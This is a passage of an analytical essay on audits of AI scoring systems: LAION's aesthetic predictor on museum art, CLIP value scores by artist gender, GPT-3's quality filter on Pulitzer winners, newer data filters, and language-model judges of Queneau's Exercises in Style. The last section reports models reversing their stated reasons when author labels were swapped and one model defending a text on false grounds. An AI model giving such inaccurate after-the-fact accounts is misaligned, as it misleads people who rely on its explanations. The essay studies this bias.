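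Schuhmann built the predictor alone and made some key choices by eye, as the video shows and the announcement confirms. Some more complex models had slightly lower errors on the human ratings, but the simple one's ranking of LAION's web images looked better to its makers. According to the video, Schuhmann's "subjective taste" also determined each dataset's weight. Scoring more paintings could not have revealed that one person's taste had helped to choose the model.

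Schuhmann trained the predictor on each photograph's average score and discarded the full spread of votes, which AVA's creators had kept. They had found that the photographs that divided voters were often unconventional. If half the voters give a photograph 8 and the other half give it 2, its average is 5, the same as for a photograph that everybody finds mediocre, so the training data doesn't show that some people loved it.

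This history makes the predictor's bias understandable, but doesn't prove which part of the training caused it. To find out, someone would have to retrain the predictor without the contest photographs, or without the AI pictures, and score WikiArt again. Thoukydidis and hlky report that hlky already retrained the predictor on the same ratings with a larger version of CLIP, so an easier test would be to score WikiArt with both predictors and see how far the low scores for abstract art depend on CLIP.

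### The missing baseline

Taylor and colleagues mostly compare works of art with one another. Their results therefore show that the predictor scores Cortès higher than Picasso, but not that Picasso's score is low by any wider standard. Schuhmann's announcement has the figures needed for a wider comparison.

Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion web images with English captions, and about 625,000 of them, or 0.026 percent, scored 6.5 or above. The Met has 177 images at that level, which is 0.071 percent of its total and 2.7 times the web's rate. Taylor and colleagues do not state the overall number for WikiArt, but cityscapes, portraits and landscapes supply 1,737 images at 6.5 or above, which is 73 percent of all such images. The total must therefore be about 2,380, or 2.9 percent of WikiArt, roughly 110 times the web's rate.

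| Images | Number scored | Reach 6 | Reach 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images with English captions | 2.37 billion | 0.51% | 0.026% |
| The Met, all departments | 249,351 | 1.3% | 0.071% |
| The Met, European Paintings | 2,289 | 21% | 1.5% |
| WikiArt, all works | 81,444 | not reported | about 2.9% |
| WikiArt, Cubist works | 2,235 | 9.4% | 0.54% |
| WikiArt, works by Picasso | 762 | 8.5% | 0.13% |
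| WikiArt, abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0% | 0% |

The web's rate should be calculated from the LAION-5B images with English captions, because Schuhmann took the 625,000 only from those, not from the full collection of almost 6 billion. Taylor and colleagues describe a dataset of about 1.2 billion images, but all of those had already scored at least 4.5. Dividing by 1.2 billion would leave out the low-scoring half of the web images while keeping the Met's low scorers, which would double the web's rate and cut the Met's lead to 1.4 times.

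The numerator, 625,000, may also be an undercount. LAION notes in a list of its datasets that its first aesthetic subset left out images that probably had watermarks or unsafe content, and the second subset may have left them out too. But the filter would have had to remove 63 percent of the web images scoring 6.5 or above to eliminate the Met's lead. It can't have removed more than about half of those scoring 4.5 or above, since 1.2 billion of the original 2.37 billion images remain. WikiArt's lead would survive unless the filter had removed 99 percent of the images scoring 6.5 or above.

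Picasso's works score low compared with Cortès's but high compared with web images. Of the 762 Picassos, 65 reach 6, about 17 times the rate for web images. Only one reaches 6.5, which is too few to conclude much, but Cubist works as a group reach 6.5 about 20 times as often as web images.

None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reaches 6, though about 25 would at the web's rate. Only about one would reach 6.5 at that rate, so the absence of any there is unremarkable. Most abstract paintings still score above the median web image. Their median is 4.94, compared with only about 4.5 for web images, and between a quarter and two-fifths of web images score higher than 4.94.

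The effect of filtering with such a predictor therefore depends on the cut-off. Schuhmann reports that the team behind the first version of Stable Diffusion trained it on images that scored 5 or more. About a quarter of the web images score that high. The abstract paintings have a median score of 4.94, so probably a little under half of them would pass too. This filter would therefore have made abstract art more common in the training data relative to ordinary pictures. A cut-off of 6 would have removed all the abstract paintings.

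Web images are an easy comparison for paintings, however. Taylor and colleagues found that the 25 most common sources of the images scoring 4.5 or above were mainly online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. AI-generated pictures of the same subjects as the paintings would be a harder test, but Taylor and colleagues did not score any.

The baseline helps explain why Ma and colleagues found that the predictor favoured oil paintings, which might otherwise seem to contradict the audit. They give no numbers, but the Met's European paintings score 6.5 or higher about 58 times as often as web images do. The predictor rates paintings higher than most other pictures, and conventional paintings higher than unconventional ones.

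### A photograph of a pot is not the pot

The predictor's input is a photograph of the museum object. For a painting, using a photograph often makes little difference, because the canvas fills the frame and the photograph shows most of what a visitor would look at. But a catalogue photograph of a Greek vase typically shows the vase centred against a plain backdrop. The predictor was trained on ratings from contest voters who were judging photographs, and they would have had little reason to vote for such a photograph, however superb the vase.

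Reproduction therefore confounds any comparison between departments. Taylor and colleagues link the low scores of African, Egyptian and Islamic art to a Western bias in the predictor, but allow that its preference for flat, figurative images may be part of the reason. Judging by their figures, it is probably a large part. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts has a median of 4.72, close to the 4.71 for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania. Only 0.03 percent of its images reach 6, compared with 0.11 percent for Islamic Art. Most of the European advantage disappears when European objects are compared with objects from elsewhere.

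Some cultural bias could remain. All the top-scoring images from the Asian Art department are apparently Japanese, although the department also covers Chinese, Korean and Indian art, some of it flat. The published counts do not separate paintings and prints from objects, or one country's works from another's. A better test would compare Islamic miniatures with European miniatures, and Chinese landscapes with Dutch ones.

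Preparing the image for CLIP causes further losses. According to Hugging Face's *openai-clip-large / preprocessor_config.json*, a copy of CLIP's settings file, the software shrinks each picture and keeps only a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. With the usual form of this procedure, a painting twice as wide as it is tall loses half its area, and a long handscroll loses nearly everything. Large canvases also lose their fine brushwork at this size. An expert who admired the original could easily disagree with the score because it is based on a different image.

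Lighting also matters. Singh and colleagues point out that museums photograph sculpture under directional lights that create highlights and shadows, but light paintings evenly. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, measured how much a change in brightness alone can affect a score. Xu made six copies of each of 210 photographs of real faces, lightening or darkening only the skin. On average, LAION's predictor scored the originals higher than either the lighter or the darker copies. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the effect was not specific to skin.

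The penalty was only about 0.07 points by Xu's measure, while the medians for European paintings and European sculpture differ by a full point. Brightness is therefore unlikely to explain much of that gap, unless it affects photographs of sculpture far more than photographs of faces. Xu did not test backdrop, camera angle or framing, which could matter more.

Xu also ran the experiment on AI-generated faces, where darkening the skin raised the predictor's scores. On real photographs, it slightly lowered them. An auditor studying how photography affects the scores of museum objects should therefore use real photographs. The auditor could score several views of the same pot, taken against different backdrops and in different light. If the scores for one pot vary as much as the scores for different pots, they are a poor measure of the pots themselves.

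### Asking CLIP for masterpieces

Singh and colleagues tested whether an AI system would undervalue art by women. They collected 1,500 records from nine departments of the Met and scored 743 works, 534 by men and 209 by women. They used two versions of CLIP, OpenAI's original and OpenCLIP, which was trained on 2 billion web images from LAION.

CLIP measures how well an image matches a caption, not whether people prefer the image. A painting that matches the caption "an important masterpiece of fine art" resembles pictures that appear on the web with similar words. A good match may reflect fame or a gilt frame as much as merit.

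The researchers wrote three pairs of captions:

| High-value caption | Low-value caption |
|---|---|
| "an important masterpiece of fine art" | "a minor, forgettable work of art" |
| "a museum-quality masterwork" | "an amateur painting" |
| "a groundbreaking and influential artwork" | "a decorative craft object" |

They added four neutral captions, such as "a painting" and "a museum object", and had CLIP divide a probability of 1 among all ten according to how well each matched the image. For each pair, they subtracted the probability of the low-value caption from that of the high-value one. The value score is the average of the three differences:

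value = ⅓ × [(P(high₁) − P(low₁)) + (P(high₂) − P(low₂)) + (P(high₃) − P(low₃))]

This design compresses the scores into a narrow range. Because the ten probabilities add up to 1, the value can never exceed one third. If the neutral captions take 90 percent of the probability, which is quite possible for a picture that is plainly a painting, the value can't exceed 0.033, however much more probability CLIP gives to "masterpiece" than to "minor".

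With OpenAI's CLIP, works by men averaged −0.0035 and works by women −0.0067. With OpenCLIP, the averages were 0.0237 and 0.0171. Neither difference was statistically significant, with or without controls for medium, century and image shape.

### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant difference is not evidence that two groups are the same. A standard test measures how unusual the data would be if the groups did not differ. With few works or very variable scores, even a large difference could be non-significant.

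Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out differences of that size or larger. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. If both are significant, the researcher can conclude that the difference lies between the limits.

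Singh and colleagues set limits at various fractions of the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from work to work. At 0.30 standard deviations, the limits for OpenAI's CLIP were ±0.0107. The observed difference was 0.0032 in favour of men, with an uncertainty (standard error) of about 0.003. It was almost five standard errors above the lower limit and 2.6 below the upper one, so it passed both tests (p = 0.004).

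With narrower limits the conclusion no longer holds.

| Limit, in standard deviations | p, OpenAI CLIP | p, OpenCLIP | Equivalent at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.014 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.052 | No |
| 0.15 | 0.187 | 0.152 | No |

The data rule out a gap of 0.25 standard deviations but not one of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect. Whether that matters depends on the use. In a search engine that shows only the ten highest-scoring "masterpieces", a slight average advantage for one group could noticeably change who appears.

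### Why the null result clears nobody

Equivalence tests are only as informative as the scores they compare. If a bathroom scale showed random numbers, two groups of people would test as equivalent, given enough people, because the average reading would be the same in both groups. Singh and colleagues recognise this limitation. They call CLIP's value score a coarse, insensitive instrument and do not present their result as proof that CLIP is fair.

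Suppose that 2 percent of the variance in the scores came from a stable "valuation" of each work by CLIP, and the rest was noise. The standard deviation of that valuation would be √0.02, or 0.14, times that of the scores. Even if men's works outranked women's by a full standard deviation of valuation, a very large bias, the scores would differ by only 0.14 standard deviations. With enough works, the groups would still pass an equivalence test with limits of 0.25.

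Singh and colleagues' main evidence for insensitivity is that gender, medium, century and image shape together explain less than 2 percent of the variance in the scores. They treat the other 98 percent as noise, but that doesn't follow. A score that perfectly identified masterpieces might also be unrelated to all four factors, since every century has great and minor paintings. With 743 works, 11 random predictors would explain about 1.5 percent of the variance, so the 1.7 and 1.8 percent that the researchers found show little more than that these factors do not predict the scores.

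Other results in the same study are stronger evidence that the instrument is poor. Under OpenCLIP, the average Met work matched "an amateur painting" better than "a museum-quality masterwork", yet matched "an important masterpiece" better than "a minor, forgettable work". Under OpenAI's CLIP, the first preference was reversed and the second nearly disappeared. If both pairs of captions measured artistic value, the results should not depend so much on the wording and the version of CLIP. The third pair hardly measures value, because "a decorative craft object" describes a kind of thing, and a teapot would match it regardless of its quality.

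The choice of works also made differences harder to detect, because 553 of the 743 were paintings and only six were sculptures. Taylor and colleagues found large differences between departments when they scored the whole collection with a predictor that also relies on CLIP, but on a larger version. CLIP's numbers evidently contain information that distinguishes kinds of art. Comparing captions may not reveal it, or a sample made up mostly of paintings may vary too little for differences to show.

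### Who was in the sample

Of the study's 1,500 records, 618 had no artist whose gender the researchers could determine, which left 882. Another 139 had no usable image, which left the 743 that they scored. These totals are consistent, but the description of the 618 excluded works conflicts with the breakdown of all 1,500 records. Singh and colleagues count 431 textiles, ceramics and wooden objects among the 618, but the breakdown has only 115 works in the category that includes such objects. The breakdown also has 1,094 paintings. Since only 882 works remained after the first exclusion, at least 212 paintings must be among the 618, but the description lists none.

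The discrepancy affects one of their main arguments. They warn that museums often catalogued women's domestic craft without naming the maker, so an audit of named artists leaves out the work that museums had valued least. That concern is reasonable, but readers can't tell from their numbers how much craft the audit left out.

The gender labels are another weak point. Where the museum's record gave no gender, the researchers inferred it from the artist's first name. A manual check of 100 artists found 96 labels correct. Even so, the study attributes 24 percent of fifteenth-century works by named artists to women, which is hard to believe because very few women artists are documented from that period. The name dictionary may have labeled some men as women because of names such as Andrea, which is masculine in Italian and feminine in many other languages. Such mistakes mix the two groups and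 shrink any measured difference between them.

The null result would have been far more informative with a positive control, meaning a test on a case where the answer is already known. The researchers could have checked whether CLIP's value score separated celebrated paintings from amateur copies of similar subjects, photographed in the same way. The score's failure to separate men from women would count as evidence only if it passed that test. An audit of a preference model needs the same control before anyone concludes from similar scores that the model treats unusual work fairly.

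## A text-quality filter scores Pulitzer Prize winners

OpenAI used an automatic quality filter to help choose web pages for training GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested this filter against the judgements of prize juries, fact-checkers and examiners. The filter's scores agreed poorly with all three.

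### How the filter works

The researchers rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description. They took 240 million words of reference text, a third each from Wikipedia, from a collection of copyrighted e-books called Books3, and from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For contrast they took 240 million words from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages of every kind. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart:

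P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on record which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in a document. The weighted sum works as in LAION's aesthetic predictor, except that training chooses b and the weights so that reference texts score close to 1 and random web pages score close to 0. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but its input is the sum for one document because the training data contains no preferences.

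The filter classified the source correctly 91.7 percent of the time on text held out from training, but it has no access to plot, argument or metre. It splits text at white space, so it treats a line break the same as a space and can distinguish verse from prose only by the words.

Gururangan and colleagues first tested the filter on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The effect of length may come from the training data, since the held-out reference documents averaged about 900 words and the web pages about 420. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also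 tended to score higher, though school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

### News, essays and prizes

The researchers also scored 9,900 news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With so many articles, that p-value implies that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles passing any cut-off differ by only about 2 percentage points. One article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

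The second check used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, or about 1 percent of the variance. The essay's topic mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while the averages for the other seven topics ranged from 0.04 to 0.22. Essays on group travel, which tended to include personal stories, averaged 0.05. On the same topic, highly marked essays scored only about 7.5 percentage points above poorly marked ones.

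This is the clearest of the three results because the examiners marked every topic on a common scale. The filter scored essays about advertising much higher than essays about travel, and no examiner would accept that the difference in quality was that large. The filter was evidently responding to the vocabulary that came with the topic.

For the literary check, the researchers scored Pulitzer-winning books. Winning poetry and drama scored below winning non-fiction and fiction, and even below a set that Gururangan and colleagues label fan fiction. That label is misleading because the set is BookCorpus, which they describe elsewhere as 7,185 self-published novels. Still, few critics would expect a typical self-published novel to outrank a Pulitzer-winning play.

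The books came from Books3 and Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly older books. Books3 also supplied a third of the reference text that the filter was trained to rate highly, so the choice of books should, if anything, have helped the winners. Poems and plays scored low even though some came from Books3.

### Why genre drives the score

People often describe such a filter as measuring resemblance to its reference texts. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. Suppose the filter trains on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages, and separates them as well as possible. Its score for a document x is then

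s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how probable the document is among the reference texts and p_web(x) how probable it is among web pages. A document scores high if it is much more typical of the reference texts than of the web. Being typical of the reference texts is not enough if the web is full of similar documents.

An invented example shows how this could give a whole genre low scores. Suppose one reference document in 1,000 looks like a play, and one web page in 500 does, because chat logs and interview transcripts also consist of dialogue. If the filter detects only the genre, every play, whether *Death of a Salesman* or a school sketch, scores 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.002), or one third.

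The high scores of self-published novels fit this account. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the most common authors in Books3 write mainly romance, mystery and children's books. A self-published romance resembles those books much more closely than a verse play does. Plays also use "I" and "you" often and are shorter than most novels. Both features lowered scores in the school newspapers, though nobody has measured whether they do so in books.

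### Should prize winners have scored high?

Gururangan and colleagues reason that if the filter's scores matched the judgments of literary awards, most Pulitzer winners would score high. This test is too strict, because Pulitzer juries compare works only within categories such as drama, poetry and history. A filter could rank every play exactly as the drama jury would and still fail the test if it scored all plays half a point lower.

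This is the prompt-offset problem again, with genres in place of prompts, and the remedy is again to compare works within the same genre. Gururangan and colleagues report no scores for plays or poetry that did not win, so their results can't show whether the filter ranks a winning play above or below an ordinary one. They do show that scores differ greatly between genres, and that a single cut-off for all genres would remove more poetry and drama than non-fiction.

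Unlike a prize jury, the filter was meant to find text that makes a better language model, and a great verse play could be poor material for that. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo et al., 2025) estimated which mixture of web pages would best prepare a small model for MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Creative writing made up 1.9 percent of the paper's web text but only 0.4 percent of the best mixture. Exam questions don't test whether a model can write a scene, so this result doesn't measure the merit of creative writing, but a developer who wants good exam results has a reason to filter it out.

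OpenAI applied the filter only to Common Crawl and added books to GPT-3's training data separately, so a low score would not have kept out a published play. The works at risk of exclusion were poems, scripts and stories that existed only on the web.

Even so, "quality" is the wrong word for what the filter measures. The news and essay checks don't depend on genre in the same way, and the filter did badly on both. It wasn't a reliable way to select useful training data either, since Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Leo Gao in which aggressive filtering of this kind made models worse at later tasks. They conclude that no general standard of good text exists, and they don't treat the Pulitzers as an exception, noting that most winners have been white and male.

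### What replaced the filter

Developers still filter web text with classifiers, but many now use them to select for different qualities. Two influential successors date from 2024. For FineWeb-Edu, the language model Llama 3 rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model was trained to reproduce its ratings. The DCLM filter is closer to GPT-3's. It scores text based on words and word pairs, but its reference texts are mostly conversations with GPT-4, along with answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

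The two filters differ in which pages they rate highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which introduces a large training dataset, compared their selections and found that the 1,000 websites contributing most to each had only 368 in common. It therefore combined several classifiers to build the dataset.

Wettig and colleagues measured how each filter changes the mix of genres. They used an automatic classifier to sort web pages into 24 formats, then had each filter select about 15 percent of the text. The table shows the share of text in some of those formats.

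| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

FineWeb-Edu kept about 10 percent of the creative writing, while DCLM kept about 43 percent, so the Pulitzer result doesn't show that quality filters in general disfavour literature. DCLM's reference conversations may include many requests for stories, which would explain its preference, but Wettig and colleagues did not test this.

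They tested how much of each filter's usefulness comes from genre by training models on randomly chosen pages, mixed in the same proportions of topics and formats as the filter's selection. Random pages in these proportions achieved 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in average benchmark accuracy but only 35 percent of DCLM's, so DCLM's benefit depends more on which pages it picks within a genre.

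Style affects the newer filters even when the content stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two Nvidia filters rose by more. Depending on the filter, roughly 5 to 7 percent of pages went from failing to passing at the usual cut-off of 3. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas, including books and literature.

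This design is better than the Pulitzer check because it compares each page with its own rewrite, but the rewriting may have made some pages clearer and so more educational. People also rated 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. This suggests that some of the bias comes from the model that supplied the training labels.

As with LAION's predictor, the effect depends on the cut-off. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of openly licensed text, used a version of the DCLM filter with an extremely low threshold, just to remove noise, so unusual prose would probably pass in most cases. It filtered code more strictly, keeping only programs that other classifiers rated as educational and well documented, nearly the opposite of what an obfuscation contest rewards.

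### Have the newer filters faced literature?

No published study appears to have run the newer filters on prize-winning or otherwise curated literature. Developers check their filters in other ways. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes two checks. The researchers read the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples, then trained a small language model on the filtered text and measured its performance. Neither check would reveal that a filter was discarding good poetry unless the 50 samples included some or the benchmarks tested for it.

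The nearest evidence on verse comes from hip hop lyrics. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's, on African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. Thirteen of the filters favoured web pages in mainstream English over pages in African American Language. Twelve scored tweets in African American Language above hip hop lyrics, even though the lyrics were over 20 times as long on average. If longer texts score higher, as they did in the school newspapers, length can't explain that result. But the researchers picked the lyrics at random, so the test doesn't show how filters score the genre's most admired works.

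*Good Books are Complex Matters* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) used no quality filter, but it gives a reason to expect such filters to have trouble within a single genre, the novel. It measured how well GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, could predict the next word in 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. Canonical novels were the least predictable. Novels by Nobel laureates and those longlisted for the Pulitzer Prize or the National Book Award were also less predictable than bestsellers. *Perplexing Canon* (Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, found a similar gap between prestigious and popular fiction.

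Some filters keep the text that a language model predicts most accurately. Such a filter could well rank a bestseller above a Pulitzer contender. Both are novels, so genre would not explain the ranking, but the age of the books might, since older prose is probably harder for GPT-2 to predict. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM don't score predictability directly, so the result may not apply to them.

The missing test would take few resources. An auditor could run each filter on longlisted novels and bestsellers from the same decade, and on winning and ordinary poetry collections from the same years. FineWeb-Edu's filter processes at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so the auditor would have to score several passages from each book. A single score from the opening might reflect little more than the title page and the dedication.

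## People and language models judge Queneau's Exercises in Style

Gururangan and colleagues' Pulitzer test compared plays with novels and non-fiction, so genre could explain most of the differences in score. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, published in French in 1947, largely avoids that problem because it tells one trivial story 99 times, and the versions differ mostly in style. On a crowded Paris bus, the narrator sees a young man with a long neck and an odd hat quarrel with another passenger. Two hours later the narrator sees the young man again, getting a friend's advice about a button on his overcoat. One version is a sonnet, another is full of exclamations and another avoids the letter e.

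Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used *Exercises in Style* to test how far judgements of style depend on who the judge thinks wrote a text. Their experiments are probably the closest published work to an audit of preference models on experimental prose, although the judges were people and language models.

### Two versions of the same exercise

The researchers took 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story, "Notation", and a short instruction, such as "rewrite this as a haiku". They removed any introductory remarks from GPT-4's output but otherwise left it unchanged. Judges then saw "Notation", a short description of the style and the two versions, and chose the version that better matched the style.

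The 556 people, recruited online, each judged five pairs. About a third saw no author labels and a third saw true ones. The rest saw swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau and Queneau's to GPT-4. Thirteen language models judged the same pairs under the same three conditions, three times each.

The table shows how often the judges chose the AI version. The label effect is the rate with swapped labels minus the rate with true labels. The third and fourth rows come from follow-up tests with different labels, and the last row comes from a second study.

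| Judges and labels | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models, same labels as people | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| Models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

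Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, much as readers in other experiments have preferred AI poems to canonical ones. When the texts were labelled, both people and models shifted towards the one labelled as human-written, and the models shifted 2.5 times as far. Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did on average. Some of that difference may come from people who answered carelessly, since they would have ignored the labels as well as the texts.

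In the second study, 14 models each wrote versions of all 30 exercises, and each model judged all the models' versions against Queneau's. The effect therefore isn't specific to GPT-4's prose. It varied widely across pairs of judge and writer, from 70 points in favour of the human label to about 7 points against it. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones could behave differently.

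### How much Queneau's name adds

In the first study, one label credited Queneau and Wright by name and the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin worried that this gave Queneau's side extra prestige, so they ran follow-up tests with neutral or more flattering labels. With the neutral labels, the effect fell by about a third, from 34.3 points to 23.1, though they describe the follow-up effects as comparable in size to the original.

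Nearly all of that drop comes from the condition with true labels. Models chose Queneau's text about half the time without labels, 60.4 percent of the time when the label was "Human-authored" and 70.2 percent when it named Queneau. For GPT-4's text, naming Queneau instead of using the "Human-authored" label made much less difference, raising the share from 62.7 to 64.1 percent. Perhaps some models recognised Queneau's text, so his name helped only when it was on the right text. But the wording of the AI label also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the name.

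Suppose a scoring model undervalues experimental prose but has learned to associate Queneau's name with praise. If the auditor's prompt names him, that association could raise the score and hide the bias the audit was meant to find. The auditor should therefore remove authors' names, titles and translators' credits from both the prompt and the text. The auditor could then measure the influence of reputation separately by scoring the same works again with true and false names.

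### The average hides strong preferences

Without labels, the models had strong preferences on individual exercises, but these cancelled out to an average of 49.4 percent. Haverals and Martin take this average to mean that the models chose essentially at random, and so that the two sets of texts seemed equally good, but their results for individual exercises don't support that.

| Exercise | People choosing GPT-4's version, no labels | Models choosing GPT-4's version, no labels |
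|---|---|---|
| Logical analysis | 87% | 95% |
| Haiku | 57% | 92% |
| West Indian | 70% | 90% |
| Science Fiction | 50% | 79% |
| Cockney | 63% | 59% |
| Telegraphic | 56% | 18% |
| Feminine | 27% | 3% |
| Hesitation | 3% | 0% |

Across all 30 exercises, the models' rates correlate with people's at about 0.8. The true agreement may be closer, because only about 30 people judged each pair without labels, so any single rate for people could be off by as much as 18 points. Unlike the audits of paintings, this test had lay people and models judge the same works under the same prompt. Where these models rejected an unusual text, lay people usually leaned the same way.

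Both groups also seem to have favoured GPT-4 when Queneau's version was hard to read. Seven of the styles distort spelling, word forms or word order: Apocope (which cuts off the ends of words), Cockney, Dog Latin, For ze Frrensh, Spoonerisms, Synchysis (which jumbles words) and West Indian. In these seven, models chose GPT-4's version 72 percent of the time on average and people 68 percent. In the other 23, models chose it 43 percent of the time on average and people 51 percent. The pattern is only suggestive because the styles were grouped after the results were known.

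The models chose GPT-4's haiku over Queneau's, in Wright's translation, 92 percent of the time, although only Queneau's fit the description given to judges. That description specified three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and GPT-4's second line has eight. GPT-4's haiku does read more smoothly than Queneau's, which is a bare string of words ending "station button friend".

Most of the other styles have no rule to check, which limits what can be concluded from the judges' choices. Judges were asked which version better fits the named style, not which is better written. A judge could admire Queneau's science fiction, with its invented alien words, and still pick GPT-4's space station as the more typical example. The design also helped GPT-4 because, unlike Queneau, it was given instructions that closely matched the descriptions judges later used. For Animism, personifying the hat was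 part of both.

### The same feature, praised and faulted

The models also explained their choices, so the researchers could check whether the labels changed their reasons too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented vocabulary in Queneau's science fiction exercise, including "astrohelicoptering", when the labels were true, but called the same vocabulary excessive when the labels were swapped.

Labels affected the models' choices even when the exercise had a clear rule. Wright's version of the lipogram, which must avoid the letter e, follows the rule, but GPT-4's contains nine e's, four of them in French place names. Models chose GPT-4's faulty version 37 percent of the time without labels, 29 percent with true labels and 64 percent when it was labelled as Queneau's. GPT-4o Mini's output defended this version on the mistaken grounds that it avoided the letter.

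When they saw no labels, 47 percent of people chose the faulty version, so Haverals and Martin are too generous in concluding that people held to the rule regardless of the label. The figure was 39 percent with true labels and 18 percent with swapped ones, but each group had just over 30 people, so the drop to 18 percent could be chance.

To see how common such reversals are, the researchers took 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second study. In each pair, one model discussed the same two texts twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels swapped. Three other language models sorted the arguments into six categories, which two people had first tried out on 98 pairs. Swapping the labels changed the model's choice in 32.5 percent of pairs. When both explanations discussed vocabulary or spelling, that argument went from favoring one text to favoring the other 31 percent of the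 time, compared with 30 percent for formal rules, 13 percent for novelty and 9 percent for clarity.

Labels also affected which arguments came up. Of the pairs in which novelty came up, 52 percent raised it only under true labels and 22 percent only under swapped ones. For clarity, the figures were 15 and 43 percent. The models tended to rate Queneau's texts as more original but less clear than the AI versions whatever the labels, but they talked more about originality when his text had the human label and more about its lack of clarity when it had the AI label. Experimental writing is especially exposed to this effect because it can usually be both praised as original and criticized as unclear.

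These explanations are weak evidence of how the models made their choices, because each model chose first and gave its reasons afterwards. The models moved at least one argument to the other side in 96 percent of the pairs where the choice changed, and in about 1 percent of the others. An auditor shouldn't treat a judge's fluent account of a work's faults as support for the work's low score.

### Recognising a text without its author's name

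A model trained on a famous text may recognise it without a label. Haverals and Martin's unlabelled condition was also not fully blind, because the instructions to the models named Queneau as the author of "Notation". That would help a model trained on the book identify the original version.

The researchers asked people whether they knew the book. Their published percentages imply that the 21 people who had read it and saw no labels chose GPT-4's versions about 44 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for everyone else who saw no labels. These readers may have recognised Queneau's text or just liked such writing more, and with so few people the difference could also be partly luck.

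*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) provides direct evidence that models recognise literature. Moëll had DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, rate 30 short texts ranging from celebrated novels to anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, the model named the author or work for four of the five literary passages, including the opening of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, but for none of the 20 news, blog and social media texts. The four recognised passages averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, received 8. With only one unrecognised literary passage, this can't show that recognition raised the scores.

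Moëll then tried two ways of separating recognition from quality, but neither quite works. Imitations of the five authors averaged 7.8 over repeated runs, against 9.3 for the originals, but the originals are presumably better written. Rewriting the Woolf passage in neutral prose lowered its score by 5.7 points, but this may have made the passage unrecognisable as well as dull. Replacing a few words with simpler ones left the passages easy to recognise and lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average. That could mean that vocabulary has little effect on DeepSeek R1's ratings, or that the model could still identify the authors.

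Even a small model can often name an author from one sentence. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) tested Llama-3 8b on sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels by 27 authors. Without any extra training, it named the right author 33 percent of the time. It was right for 88 percent of the Dickens sentences, though a model that guesses Dickens for any Victorian sentence would also do well on those. It was right for 1.3 percent of the sentences by Marie Corelli, a bestselling late Victorian novelist whom few people now read.

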